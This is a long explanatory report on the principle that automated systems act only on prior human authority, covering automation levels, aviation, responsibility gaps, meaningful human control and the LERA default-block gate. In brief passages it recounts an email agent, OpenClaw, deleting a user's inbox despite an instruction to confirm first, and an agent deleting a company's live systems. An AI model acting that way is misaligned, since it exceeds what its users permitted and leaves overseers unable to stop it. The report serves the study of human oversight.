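# Requiring human authority and responsibility before automated systems act

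## What the principle says and where it comes from

Requiring human authority before automated systems act is a principle for designing software, vehicles and other machines that can affect the world without a person carrying out each step. Under this principle, a system may act only on authority already given by a person or an answerable institution that has judged whether the action should happen at all. Authority is the recognised right to permit, forbid or stop an action, and being technically able to perform the action does not confer that right. Judgment means deciding whether an action should happen, rather than calculating the best way to do it. Engineers developed much of this vocabulary for undersea vehicles and airliners between the 1970s and 2000. The same question of authority now arises with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, for instance to run commands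 or make payments.

Suppose a public agency pays income support and uses software to compare claims with tax and address records. Every day the software flags 2,000 payments for suspension because of mismatches in the records. Ten caseworkers are available to review the flags, so each has 200 cases a day, or 2 minutes and 24 seconds per case in an eight-hour day without breaks. Execution, the step at which a proposed action takes effect, happens when a payment stops, and some recipients need that payment for rent. The software could stop all 2,000 payments by itself, but under the principle it may stop a payment only if someone with the right to make that decision has already made it, either case by case or by giving permission in advance for a defined class of cases.

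### Loops, levels and stages

People often describe human control of machines in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they initiate or approve the action. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself but they can abort the action. A person is out of the loop if no human action is involved. Bonnie Docherty applied this division to weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch.

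The phrase "human in the loop" has become vague in some uses. In machine learning it often means that people help to build a model, for example by labelling data, which has nothing to do with permission to act. *AI decision-making*, a January 2025 article by Bonderud on IBM's website, advises businesses to keep humans in the loop and gives two possible meanings: staff approve directly before the AI can act, or someone occasionally reviews the outcomes. In a benefits office, the first would require a caseworker to approve stopping any payment. With only occasional review, the system could stop payments to 2,000 households today, and a reviewer might learn of a few of those cases next month.

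A finer scale came from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles, with their manipulators and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Their report listed ten levels, which later authors reworded and reprinted many times. The table paraphrases the commonly used version and adds what each level would mean for a suspended payment.

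| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Caseworkers search the records themselves |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The software lists every possible response to a mismatch |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The software lists two or three responses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software recommends suspension; a caseworker carries it out |
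| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The payment stops after a caseworker clicks yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment stops at 5 p.m. unless a caseworker objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The payment stops and a caseworker receives a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | A caseworker finds out by looking up the case |
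| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The software's own rules determine which cases produce a notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Caseworkers have no part in it |

The important step for this principle is from level five to level six. If the ten caseworkers get through 1,200 of the day's flags by the end of the day, the other 800 payments continue at level five, because the system can't suspend a payment without a person's approval (a default-block design). At level six, those 800 payments stop without anyone having looked at them. The two offices could have identical software, staff and screens. From level seven upward, a person learns of the suspension only after it has happened and can at best reverse it.

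The ten levels treat a job as a single thing, which it seldom is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a low or a high degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. In the benefits office, these stages are collecting the records, finding the mismatches, proposing a suspension and stopping the payment. The agency could automate the first two completely and still make the last one wait for a caseworker. The caseworker's job would change even so. Parasuraman and his co-authors write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and a caseworker who used to look for irregularities would now spend the day judging the software's selection. They proposed that designers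 choose the level for each stage mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by factors such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

Researchers dispute how much these scales help designers. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a colleague's critique, agreed that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and wrote of "a frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. This is a serious objection to using the levels to predict how well people and machines will perform together. It is a weaker objection to using them as this report does, only to identify whose approval or veto an action depends on, and when.

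### Origins in the cockpit, and a slide from IBM

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), written for NASA, is an early and detailed statement of what it takes for a person to stay in command of automation. Ground proximity warnings, introduced in 1975, had sharply reduced the number of accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground, but a different kind of accident had begun to appear. Before crashes at Detroit and Dallas, the automatic warning that should have told the crew that the aircraft was not set up for takeoff did not work, and the crews had apparently not made the checks that their procedures required. After years of dependable service, pilots had come to treat such warnings as their first line of defence, although designers had meant them as a second. The US airlines' trade association complained that nobody had a scientifically based philosophy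 for dividing tasks between pilot and machine, and Billings set out to supply one.

Billings began with the axiom of civil aviation that the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Federal regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to match that responsibility. Billings then drew a chain of corollaries from the axiom.

- To command, the operator must be involved, whether by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it.
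- To be involved, the operator must be informed. Without a continuing flow of information about the flight, involvement "becomes random".
- The operator must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail in unexpected ways.
- The automation must therefore be predictable. A pilot recognises a fault as a departure from normal behaviour, and so has to know what normal behaviour is.
- The automation must also be able to monitor the operator, since people fail too.
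- Each side must know the other's intent, because a monitor that does not know what an action is for cannot tell whether it is a mistake.

A caseworker whose screen shows only a name, a risk score and a button has formal authority over the suspension but meets hardly any of these conditions.

Billings also named two ways of running a highly automated aircraft. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set, but waits for the pilot's agreement before it begins a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. Under management by exception, it does everything itself unless the pilot intervenes. The Airbus A320 would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it, and Billings knew of no earlier example of management by consent in aircraft automation. Flight management systems at the time did most things by exception, and could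 conduct an entire flight that way.

He tentatively supported consent because he thought it would keep pilots involved and let them stop an inappropriate action, and he expected it to matter more once "smart" decision-making systems arrived. But he insisted that the consent be informed, and he wrote that researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming "perfunctory". He relied on accident reports, incident reports and 35 years of work with pilots and manufacturers, and had no experiment that compared the two arrangements. He also noted that one could stretch the idea of consent to cover almost anything. For example, a pilot who can switch off an automatic stabiliser might be said to consent to it all the time. Under the definitions used here, this is management by exception, because the device acts whether or not the pilot has thought about it.

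Two cockpit designs in the report show how authority can shift implicitly. The A320's flight computers prevented the pilot from exceeding certain limits of pitch and bank, while the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 let a pilot override comparable protections by pulling harder on the controls. Billings observed that hard limits put the designer, rather than the pilot, in ultimate command. He did not claim to know which approach was safer, because the emergencies that would settle the question are so rare. The MD-11 managed its subsystems more automatically than the A320 did, and reconfigured many of them after a failure without the pilot's approval. But its makers did not fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its mission. Five years later, Billings's follow-up report, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), linked many incidents and a few serious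 accidents to automation that was too complex, too autonomous, too tightly coupled or too opaque, or that gave its operators inadequate feedback.

A much better-known statement of the idea is a single typed page that circulates online as an IBM training slide from 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and concludes that a computer must therefore "never make a management decision". The conclusion does not follow from the premise alone, since whoever handed the decision to the computer can still answer for it. The page's origin is also unconfirmed. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said that it came from internal IBM training in 1979. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers. IBM's corporate archive searched for it several times without finding it, though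 branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The original can no longer be examined because, according to its owner, a flood destroyed it in 2019.

An article by Bonderud on IBM's website now quotes the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". This adds little evidence, because Bonderud gives no further reference and the company's own archivist had found nothing. Bonderud doesn't endorse the line either, and answers "Maybe" to the question of whether AI should make management decisions. People who enlarged the photograph have made out part of another page through the thin paper, which describes a computer as having whatever authority its social environment grants it and no accountability. That sounds like a real course handout, and the slide is probably genuine. But only one person vouches for the date and the company's name, and even a genuine handout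 from a branch office would not establish that IBM had such a policy. The slide can't have had much influence on the engineers, since it became public only in 2017.

### Automation and human control can both be high

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the ten levels' suggestion that more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can be high or low on each. A mousetrap is low on both. Playing the piano involves much human control and little automation. An airbag is highly automated and allows little human control, because nobody has time to intervene. A phone camera is high on both because it sets focus and aperture and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user chooses the picture and can touch the screen to correct the focus.

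Shneiderman's most instructive case is the pump that gives pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could set doses from the time of day and body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design gives the patient a trigger, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design combines automation with patient control: the patient squeezes the trigger when they want more relief, software uses data about the patient and the disease to calculate a dose within the hospital's limits, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

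The benefits office could divide its work in a similar way. Its software could read every record, rank the mismatches, gather the relevant documents and draft the letter to the recipient, while a payment would still stop only on a caseworker's authority. More automation of this kind might well improve the decision if it helped the caseworker make better use of those two minutes. The principle allows automation, but it forbids any system, crude or sophisticated, from acting without prior authority.

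Shneiderman also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of too much automation. Its designers believed that its automatic flight-control system, MCAS, could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control, for him, means machines that let people make deadly mistakes, and he approves of interlocks such as the one that keeps a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers the ground. He concedes that nobody yet has an objective measure of either dimension, so placing a product on his chart is partly a matter of opinion. By control he mostly means steering a device and seeing what it does, which is different from having the right to decide. A caseworker may have an excellent screen, full information and a working stop button, but still have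 no right under the agency's rules to refuse a suspension.

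## Authority, judgment and responsibility told apart

A caseworker may have to sign a suspension, and may have to explain it when the recipient complains, even if the agency's rules don't allow the caseworker to refuse it. Organisations can divide authority, judgment and responsibility between different people in this way, or assign one of the three to nobody.

Authority comes from a source that others recognise, such as a statute, a contract or an owner's consent. Anyone can exercise judgment about whether an action should happen, even without authority. Responsibility includes a duty to see to an outcome beforehand and to answer for it afterwards. Liability is the legal obligation to pay or be punished for harm, and it may fall on someone who did not make the decision and made no mistake.

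In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues, engineers who worked on highly automated cars, discussed authority and responsibility alongside ability and control. They define ability as having the means, including time, tools and staff as well as skill, to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. Control is using that ability to make a situation develop as one prefers. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do, and they note that a system's designer usually fixes this in advance. As the benefits office shows, an actor can easily have one of these without the others.

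| In the benefits office | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The software has working credentials for the payment system, but nobody entitled to do so has permitted it to stop payments | Ability | Authority |
| The director may stop any payment, but cannot read 2,000 files a day | Authority | Ability |
| A caseworker clicks yes on all 200 cases without opening one | Authority | Judgment |
| An adviser at a charity studies a file and concludes that the suspension would be a mistake | Judgment | Authority |
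| A team leader must explain wrongful suspensions to the auditors, but may not cancel any | Responsibility | Authority |
| The agency has to compensate a tenant for a software fault that no reasonable check would have found | Liability | Any error by the agency |

Flemisch and colleagues also say how the notions should match. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

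responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

These are rarely exact quantities. The authors observe that courts may divide blame into percentages after an accident, while people who assign responsibility beforehand mostly do it in words. But a rough calculation is sometimes possible. If a proper review of a flagged payment takes 12 minutes, a caseworker can review 40 in an eight-hour day. An agency that makes the same caseworker answerable for 200 has broken the rule, and can fix this by hiring more staff, flagging fewer payments or moving the responsibility to someone else. The authors also argue that whoever has more control should bear more responsibility, and that a machine's share belongs to the people and organisations behind it. Their extreme example of a mismatch is automation that performs the whole task while the human operator keeps all the responsibility.

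In a prototype from HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, the car could take over in an emergency when the driver was too slow to react. At that moment the driver had little ability to control the car but kept the authority to override it. This mismatch was accepted knowingly because the law at the time required the driver to keep that authority.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

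Computers now do many things that resemble judgment. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was dismayed when psychiatrists proposed to use such programs with patients. Just Tech's short summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976) presents his central distinction as one between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation that people can program, while choosing comes from judgment, which can take account of things like emotions without first converting them into numbers. Weizenbaum did not think "judgment" was the right word for what a computer does. He calls the computer's result "nothing more than a determined calculation" in a passage that *Judging Computation* (2024) reproduces.

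Other writers use the two verbs the opposite way round. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) treats choosing as the more primitive act and defines a decision as the act of an agent who is responsible for it. According to *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012), software agents choose without deciding, because a decision has to come from a role that gives it weight with others. The author finds it hard to imagine an artificial agent in such a role unless it impersonates a person who holds one. Weizenbaum separates people from computers by how they think, whereas these two papers look at the position from which someone acts, which is closer to authority and responsibility.

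Weizenbaum accepted automation for some tasks. In a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he calls it appropriate to let an autopilot hold an aircraft on a predetermined course. He also grants that engineers could build a computer to interview psychiatric patients and write up their profiles, but says this doesn't settle whether anyone should delegate the task. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that computers might even reach correct decisions in some court cases, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

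John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, found the book "moralistic and incoherent". Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports his reply that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. He and the book's author disagree about whether the way a conclusion was reached matters once the conclusion is right. McCarthy has a point, since a patient who recovers has little reason to mind how. But a good cure rate doesn't determine who may put a patient in the program's care. Someone still has to weigh the evidence, including the cure rate, and decide whether to allow it.

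Weizenbaum makes two claims that do not fit together well. He insists that the limits on what people should delegate do not depend on what computers can be made to do. Yet he also writes that "since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", we should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" ties the second claim to the technology of 1976. An AI agent today can set out the reasons for and against stopping a payment, and may do it better than a tired caseworker. Philosophers can argue about whether that is judgment, but the case for human authority doesn't depend on the answer, because good judgment does not confer a right to act. The charity's adviser may understand the file better than anyone at the agency and still has no say over the payment.

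Weizenbaum said of the Vietnam War that computers "effectively chose which hamlets were to be bombed", and that the officers who operated them had no idea what went on inside the machines. If he was right, the officers had the authority and somebody would have had to answer for the bombing, but nobody had used judgment in choosing the targets.

### From responsibility to authority

The best-known argument for human authority starts from responsibility. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who had worked as a research assistant on Charles Billings's 1996 book on aviation automation, recalls how Billings used it. Researchers and officials were then enthusiastic about Free Flight, a plan to have aircraft fly random routes instead of fixed ones. They accepted that air traffic controllers would not spot every conflict between such routes and would have to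 rely on automation for that. Billings objected that the controller would still have to answer for a collision, and that "you cannot hold someone responsible" for something over which they lack full authority.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. When an automated system does harm, courts, employers and the public will hold people responsible.
2. Nobody should have to answer for something over which they had no authority.
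3. So people must have authority over what automated systems do.

Billings's conclusion does not quite follow from the two premises, because an aviation authority could also remove the injustice by relieving controllers of responsibility for conflicts that only the automation can detect. His argument works when something rules this out, as American law does for pilots. Aerospace America (2026) reported a talk by Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State. She cited a federal rule, Part 91.3, under which the pilot in command is responsible for the flight however much of it is automated, even if the pilot is on the ground. Pilots can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, she said, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome".

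Pritchett thinks current designs make this arrangement unfair. Most automation cannot detect that it is reaching its limits, so a pilot has to watch for a rare failure and then recover from it at once. A 1951 National Research Council report had already found that people are bad at this. The right to take authority back is of little use to a pilot who learns too late that there was a reason to use it. Pritchett wants automation that shows what it is doing and signals that it needs help before it reaches its limits.

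Billings's demand for full authority is too strong, because no pilot has authority over the weather or over what another aircraft does. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, reject the blanket rule that the human must have final authority over automation, and say that whether the rule is right depends on the context. The matching rule of Flemisch and colleagues avoids this problem by limiting a person's responsibility to the authority and ability they actually had.

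The argument also doesn't settle which people should have authority. If courts will hold the benefits agency, not its staff, responsible for the suspensions, then fairness requires only that the agency have authority over its software. The caseworkers would need authority themselves only if they were held personally responsible.

### When a firm answers, or nobody does

The premise that people will be held responsible may fail in two ways, one of which is that the burden falls on a company instead. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care, so an injured person need not identify an employee who made a mistake. A legislature could apply this rule to automated systems, and victims could then receive compensation even if no person had approved the system's action.

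A small Canadian case shows that an individual approver may matter little. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. In February 2024 he awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

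Rivers found Air Canada negligent, not strictly liable, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. He did not need to identify an employee who had approved the answer, and presumably there was none. This seems a perfectly good outcome for a dispute about a fare, but it would be a worse one for a tenant who loses a home after a wrongful suspension and receives compensation a year later. A firm may also come to treat such payments as an ordinary cost of business. Liability can replace the duty to answer afterwards, at least in money, but it does not ensure that anyone considered beforehand whether the action should happen. It doesn't defeat the argument from responsibility either, since the firm that pays also has the authority to correct its chatbot or switch it off.

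Responsibility can also fall on nobody. In 1972, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum warned that no human would be responsible any more for "what the machine says", and that people would then have no basis for challenging it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this worry its usual name, the responsibility gap, in 2004. He argued that people hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns while it operates can change its behaviour in ways that neither of them can foresee. Blaming them for that behaviour would be unjust, and the machine cannot answer for itself, so nobody can be held responsible. Society must then either do without such machines or accept the gap.

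Matthias and Billings started from much the same norm, that people should answer only for what they could control. Billings assumed that somebody would have to answer, and concluded that this person must have authority. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly answer, because he assumed that nobody had enough control.

Several writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) argues that any such gap would result from human decisions to deploy technology without knowing how it will behave, not from the technology's complexity. It cites an earlier proposal by Mamdani and Pitt that an owner take responsibility for everything an agent may do on the owner's behalf, without having to approve each action. Johannes Himmelreich made a related case about autonomous weapons in 2019. He argues that commanders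 have control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm because they can deploy it or hold it back, while the argument for a gap assumes they have no such control. He also argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Human subordinates are unpredictable too, and armies still hold commanders answerable for them.

Daniel Tigard went further in a 2021 paper, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices in which people ask whose values an action expressed, demand reasons for it, and impose consequences. He thinks these practices can adapt to new technology and even extend to the machines themselves.

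Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, attribute the responsibility gap around AI agents to three conditions: no single actor controls the whole causal chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing law presupposes human decisions made in sequence. A failure then becomes "everyone's and no one's". But they also insist that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. They argue that explaining the failure by calling the agent autonomous draws attention away from those decisions.

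This concedes much of what the deniers want, since somebody did decide to deploy the system and can answer for that decision. But their reply has a limit, because a system deployed with great care may still do harm that nobody could have expected. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame, as with a freak accident in a lift. A more practical difficulty is that a developer, a supplier, a manager and an operator may each have contributed a little, and each can blame the other three. An organisation can prevent much of this by recording, before the system runs, who authorised it to do what.

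### Blame without authority

The second premise is a claim about what ought to happen, but in practice people are often blamed for events they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this pattern the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. In Elish's analogy, the human operator protects the reputation of the technical system by taking the blame. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame went to the operators. A valve was stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that it had received the signal to close.

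The most discussed recent case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

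Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one the previous autumn. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

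This case is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, though people often cite it as a pure one. Vasquez had a brake pedal, the right to use it and a paid duty to watch the road, and she deserved blame for not watching. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disabled safety system or the size of the crew. Uber controlled all three and faced no criminal charge. If blame had followed authority, as the matching rule requires, Uber would have borne much more of it.

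In other crashes the driver has much less chance to intervene. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) recounts the death of Jeremy Banner in Florida in March 2019. Banner had switched on his Tesla's Autopilot only ten seconds before a truck pulled across the road, and the car drove under its trailer at full speed. David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction at Delft, describes simulation studies of how people assign responsibility in automated driving. Participants held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. An agency that puts a caseworker between its software and the public can therefore expect people to direct their complaints at the caseworker, whether or not the caseworker could have refused.

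Unfair blame shows that being blamed doesn't prove a person had authority, but it doesn't show that the norm is wrong. Better counterexamples are roles in which people properly answer for things they never saw. A minister may resign over an error made deep inside a department, and a ship's captain answers for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep. But both had authority over how others did the work. If this kind of authority counts, the norm holds, and the director of the benefits agency can fairly answer for a suspension she knew nothing about.

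### Meaningful human control

Vasquez had the right to brake, but formal authority of this kind is plainly not enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of debates about autonomous weapons, in which many people agreed that humans must stay in control but disagreed about what that required. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will and moral responsibility to give a philosophical account of the phrase. They propose two necessary conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) explains as follows.

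The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. Benefits software would meet this condition if its proposals changed when the morally relevant facts changed, for instance when a suspension would leave a child without food. It would fail if its proposals varied only with the number of mismatched records. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects. A supervisor of an automated car who doesn't know the traffic rules would not meet this condition.

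Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more practical properties from the two conditions. The group came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, design and ethnography.

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it may operate, and it stays inside that domain. The benefits agency might exclude households with a disabled child.
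- The people and the software have appropriate and compatible representations of the task and of each other's roles. If the software uses "high risk" to mean a large mismatch in the records, caseworkers must not read it as a sign of fraud.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the system's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

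The third property is close to the matching rule that Flemisch and colleagues had proposed ten years earlier. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, including several of the Delft researchers, later wrote *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, a chapter that relates meaningful human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. The other properties add requirements beyond authority, judgment and responsibility. Tracing requires a person with authority to understand the system, tracking requires the software to respond to the reasons behind a person's judgment, and the fourth property requires an employee who is responsible on paper to know it.

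One of the paper's two running examples is a company that selects job applicants from recorded video interviews. Software scores each applicant's face, voice and choice of words, and the company sets the pass mark. The company hopes to hire a more diverse staff, but the developers trained the software on its current employees' interviews and performance reviews, so it could favour applicants who resemble them. In that case, the company would have full authority over the pass mark, but the results would still not track its reasons. Neither the company nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores, so the company might not notice the problem.

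Critics of the approach complain that the concept is ill-defined and ignores the context in which people operate a system, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. When asked how anyone could link complex software to one person, Abbink said that the link often leads to an organisation or a group. He said that if those involved are not aware of their responsibility, they should admit that the system is no longer under meaningful control. He also said in 2023 that researchers had not yet fully translated the properties into working systems, or tested experimentally how design changes affect people's experience of responsibility.

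Meaningful human control also differs from prior authority. An intruder who takes over the benefits software could understand it thoroughly, make it respond to the intruder's own moral reasons and be fully aware of being responsible, but would still have no right to stop any payment. The four properties also do not require anyone to approve a suspension before it happens. An agency could satisfy all of them with software that stops payments immediately and lets a well-informed caseworker restore them the next morning.

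## What it means for authority to come first

An agency that stops payments at once and restores the wrongly stopped ones the next morning clearly acts without prior authority. Other arrangements are harder to classify because "before" has two meanings. It can mean earlier in time, as when a caseworker approves a suspension on Tuesday and the payment stops on Wednesday. It can also mean that approval is a condition, so the payment cannot stop without it. The principle requires approval to be a condition, because an approval can come earlier and still make no difference to whether the payment stops.

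Suppose the agency's software stops flagged payments at 5 p.m. unless a caseworker objects. At 3 p.m. a caseworker reads a file, agrees with the software and clicks "approve". The log shows her name and a time two hours before the suspension. But the payment would have stopped at 5 p.m. anyway, so her approval was idle. Whether an approval is idle depends on what would have happened if the approver had done nothing, however likely she was to approve. A caseworker who approves nearly every suspension still controls the outcome when no payment stops without her approval. She controls much less if, after she refuses, the software can send the case to her nine colleagues until one of them approves it.

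An instruction can also come first and have no effect. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage email, began deleting Summer Yue's inbox in February 2026. Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. The instruction had worked when she tried the agent on a small practice mailbox, but her real inbox was too large for the agent. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", meaning the loss of detail when an agent shortens its record of a long session. Yue gave the right instruction beforehand, but the agent could delete messages without her confirmation, so her protection depended entirely on its compliance. Her confirmation would have been a condition if the mail system had blocked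 all deletions without it.

### LERA and its gate

In *LERA* (Linda Energy Reliability Architecture), Liu (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a "judgment–governance architecture" based on the conditional meaning. Liu argues that designers of automated systems have components for objectives, optimisation, decisions, execution and feedback, but none for judging whether the system should act at all. Judgment comes from outside, through manual reviews or emergency stops that a system can delay or bypass. Liu calls the missing position the Judgment Root Node, which LERA is meant to fill.

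LERA has two axioms. One is that execution depends on permission, however capable the system may be. The other is that execution must be a consequence of judgment and not merely its "chronological successor". Liu also puts the requirement semi-formally. If J is a judgment, G(J) the gate's authorisation on the strength of that judgment, and E the execution, then E is defined only if G(J) has been satisfied. In ordinary logical notation:

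E ⇒ G(J)

The arrow runs one way, because someone can judge an action without the action ever taking place.

Two layers put this into effect. The judgment layer, LERA-J, may draw on algorithms, fixed rules and human judgment. It produces a signal about whether the system may act, but cannot act itself. The governance gate, LERA-G, sits on every path to execution and prevents the system from acting until LERA-J sends a valid signal. Liu wants the gate to be physically or logically separate from the software that generates decisions, so that a more capable model cannot bypass it. In the benefits office, the judgment layer would include a caseworker with the file, and the gate would be a part of the payment system that rejects any stop order without that caseworker's authorisation, however accurate the matching software becomes.

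Liu describes this as a change from default-execute, in which an action goes ahead unless someone stops it, to default-block, in which an action goes ahead only if someone has permitted it. The benefits office would make this change by moving from level six to level five of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so that payments would continue, rather than stop, when nobody had reviewed them. Liu accepts that default-block makes systems slower, but defends the delay as a deliberate trade-off in high-risk domains with irreversible consequences.

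Whether requiring human approval protects people depends on which action needs it. Holding benefit suspensions until a caseworker approves them keeps money flowing to existing recipients, but holding awards would leave new applicants without money until a caseworker was free. A computer awards the Scottish Child Payment automatically if the applicant meets the criteria and otherwise passes the claim to a caseworker, so any refusal waits for a person.

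Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, because no current can flow until someone closes the breaker. (Closing the gate in LERA likewise lets actions through.) This is a poor comparison for default-block. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines a circuit breaker as a device that opens and closes a circuit by non-automatic means and also opens it automatically when the current is too high. A household breaker may stay closed for years while current flows to every appliance, so it works more like default-execute with an automatic stop. A better comparison is the padlock that a maintenance worker puts on a machine's power switch. US safety rules normally allow only the worker who fitted the lock to remove it, so the machine cannot restart until that person decides it may.

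LERA also leaves the choice of "who or what" performs the judgment to those who govern the system. Liu writes that the system cannot fill this role itself, and that for now only people and the institutions they govern can bear responsibility for irreversible consequences. But an agency could still put a second program in the judgment layer, and the gate would work as designed.

The gate also does not depend on anyone judging well. Liu calls the quality of judgment "an optimization problem" and sets it aside. If a caseworker clicks yes on 200 unopened files, the gate receives 200 valid signals and lets 200 suspensions through. This is a problem for the axiom that execution must be a consequence of judgment, because a gate can verify where a signal came from but not whether anyone thought about the case. LERA can enforce authority, but judgment also requires time, information and attention,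 and experiments on human approval give reason to doubt that people are reliably attentive.

Liu's claim that judgment is never a precondition in current architectures is too strong. Liu argues that approval workflows, emergency stops and human-in-the-loop designs all leave execution as the default, but level five of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, published in 1978, already has the computer wait for approval. Nuclear weapons are a clearer counterexample. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code. Air Force rules also require at least two authorised people at all times, each able to detect a mistake by the other. According to *Two-man rule*, on the website The President and the Bomb, a launch from an American missile silo requires two keys placed too far apart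 for one person to turn both. Liu's own comparison for the gate, an industrial safety interlock, is also an existing device that makes execution conditional.

Not all of these devices require judgment in Liu's sense. An interlock on a factory press may check only that a guard is shut. Two officers who watch each other can catch an incorrect procedure, but someone else decides whether to use the weapon. The coded lock is closest to LERA, because the weapon stays inert until people with authority release the code.

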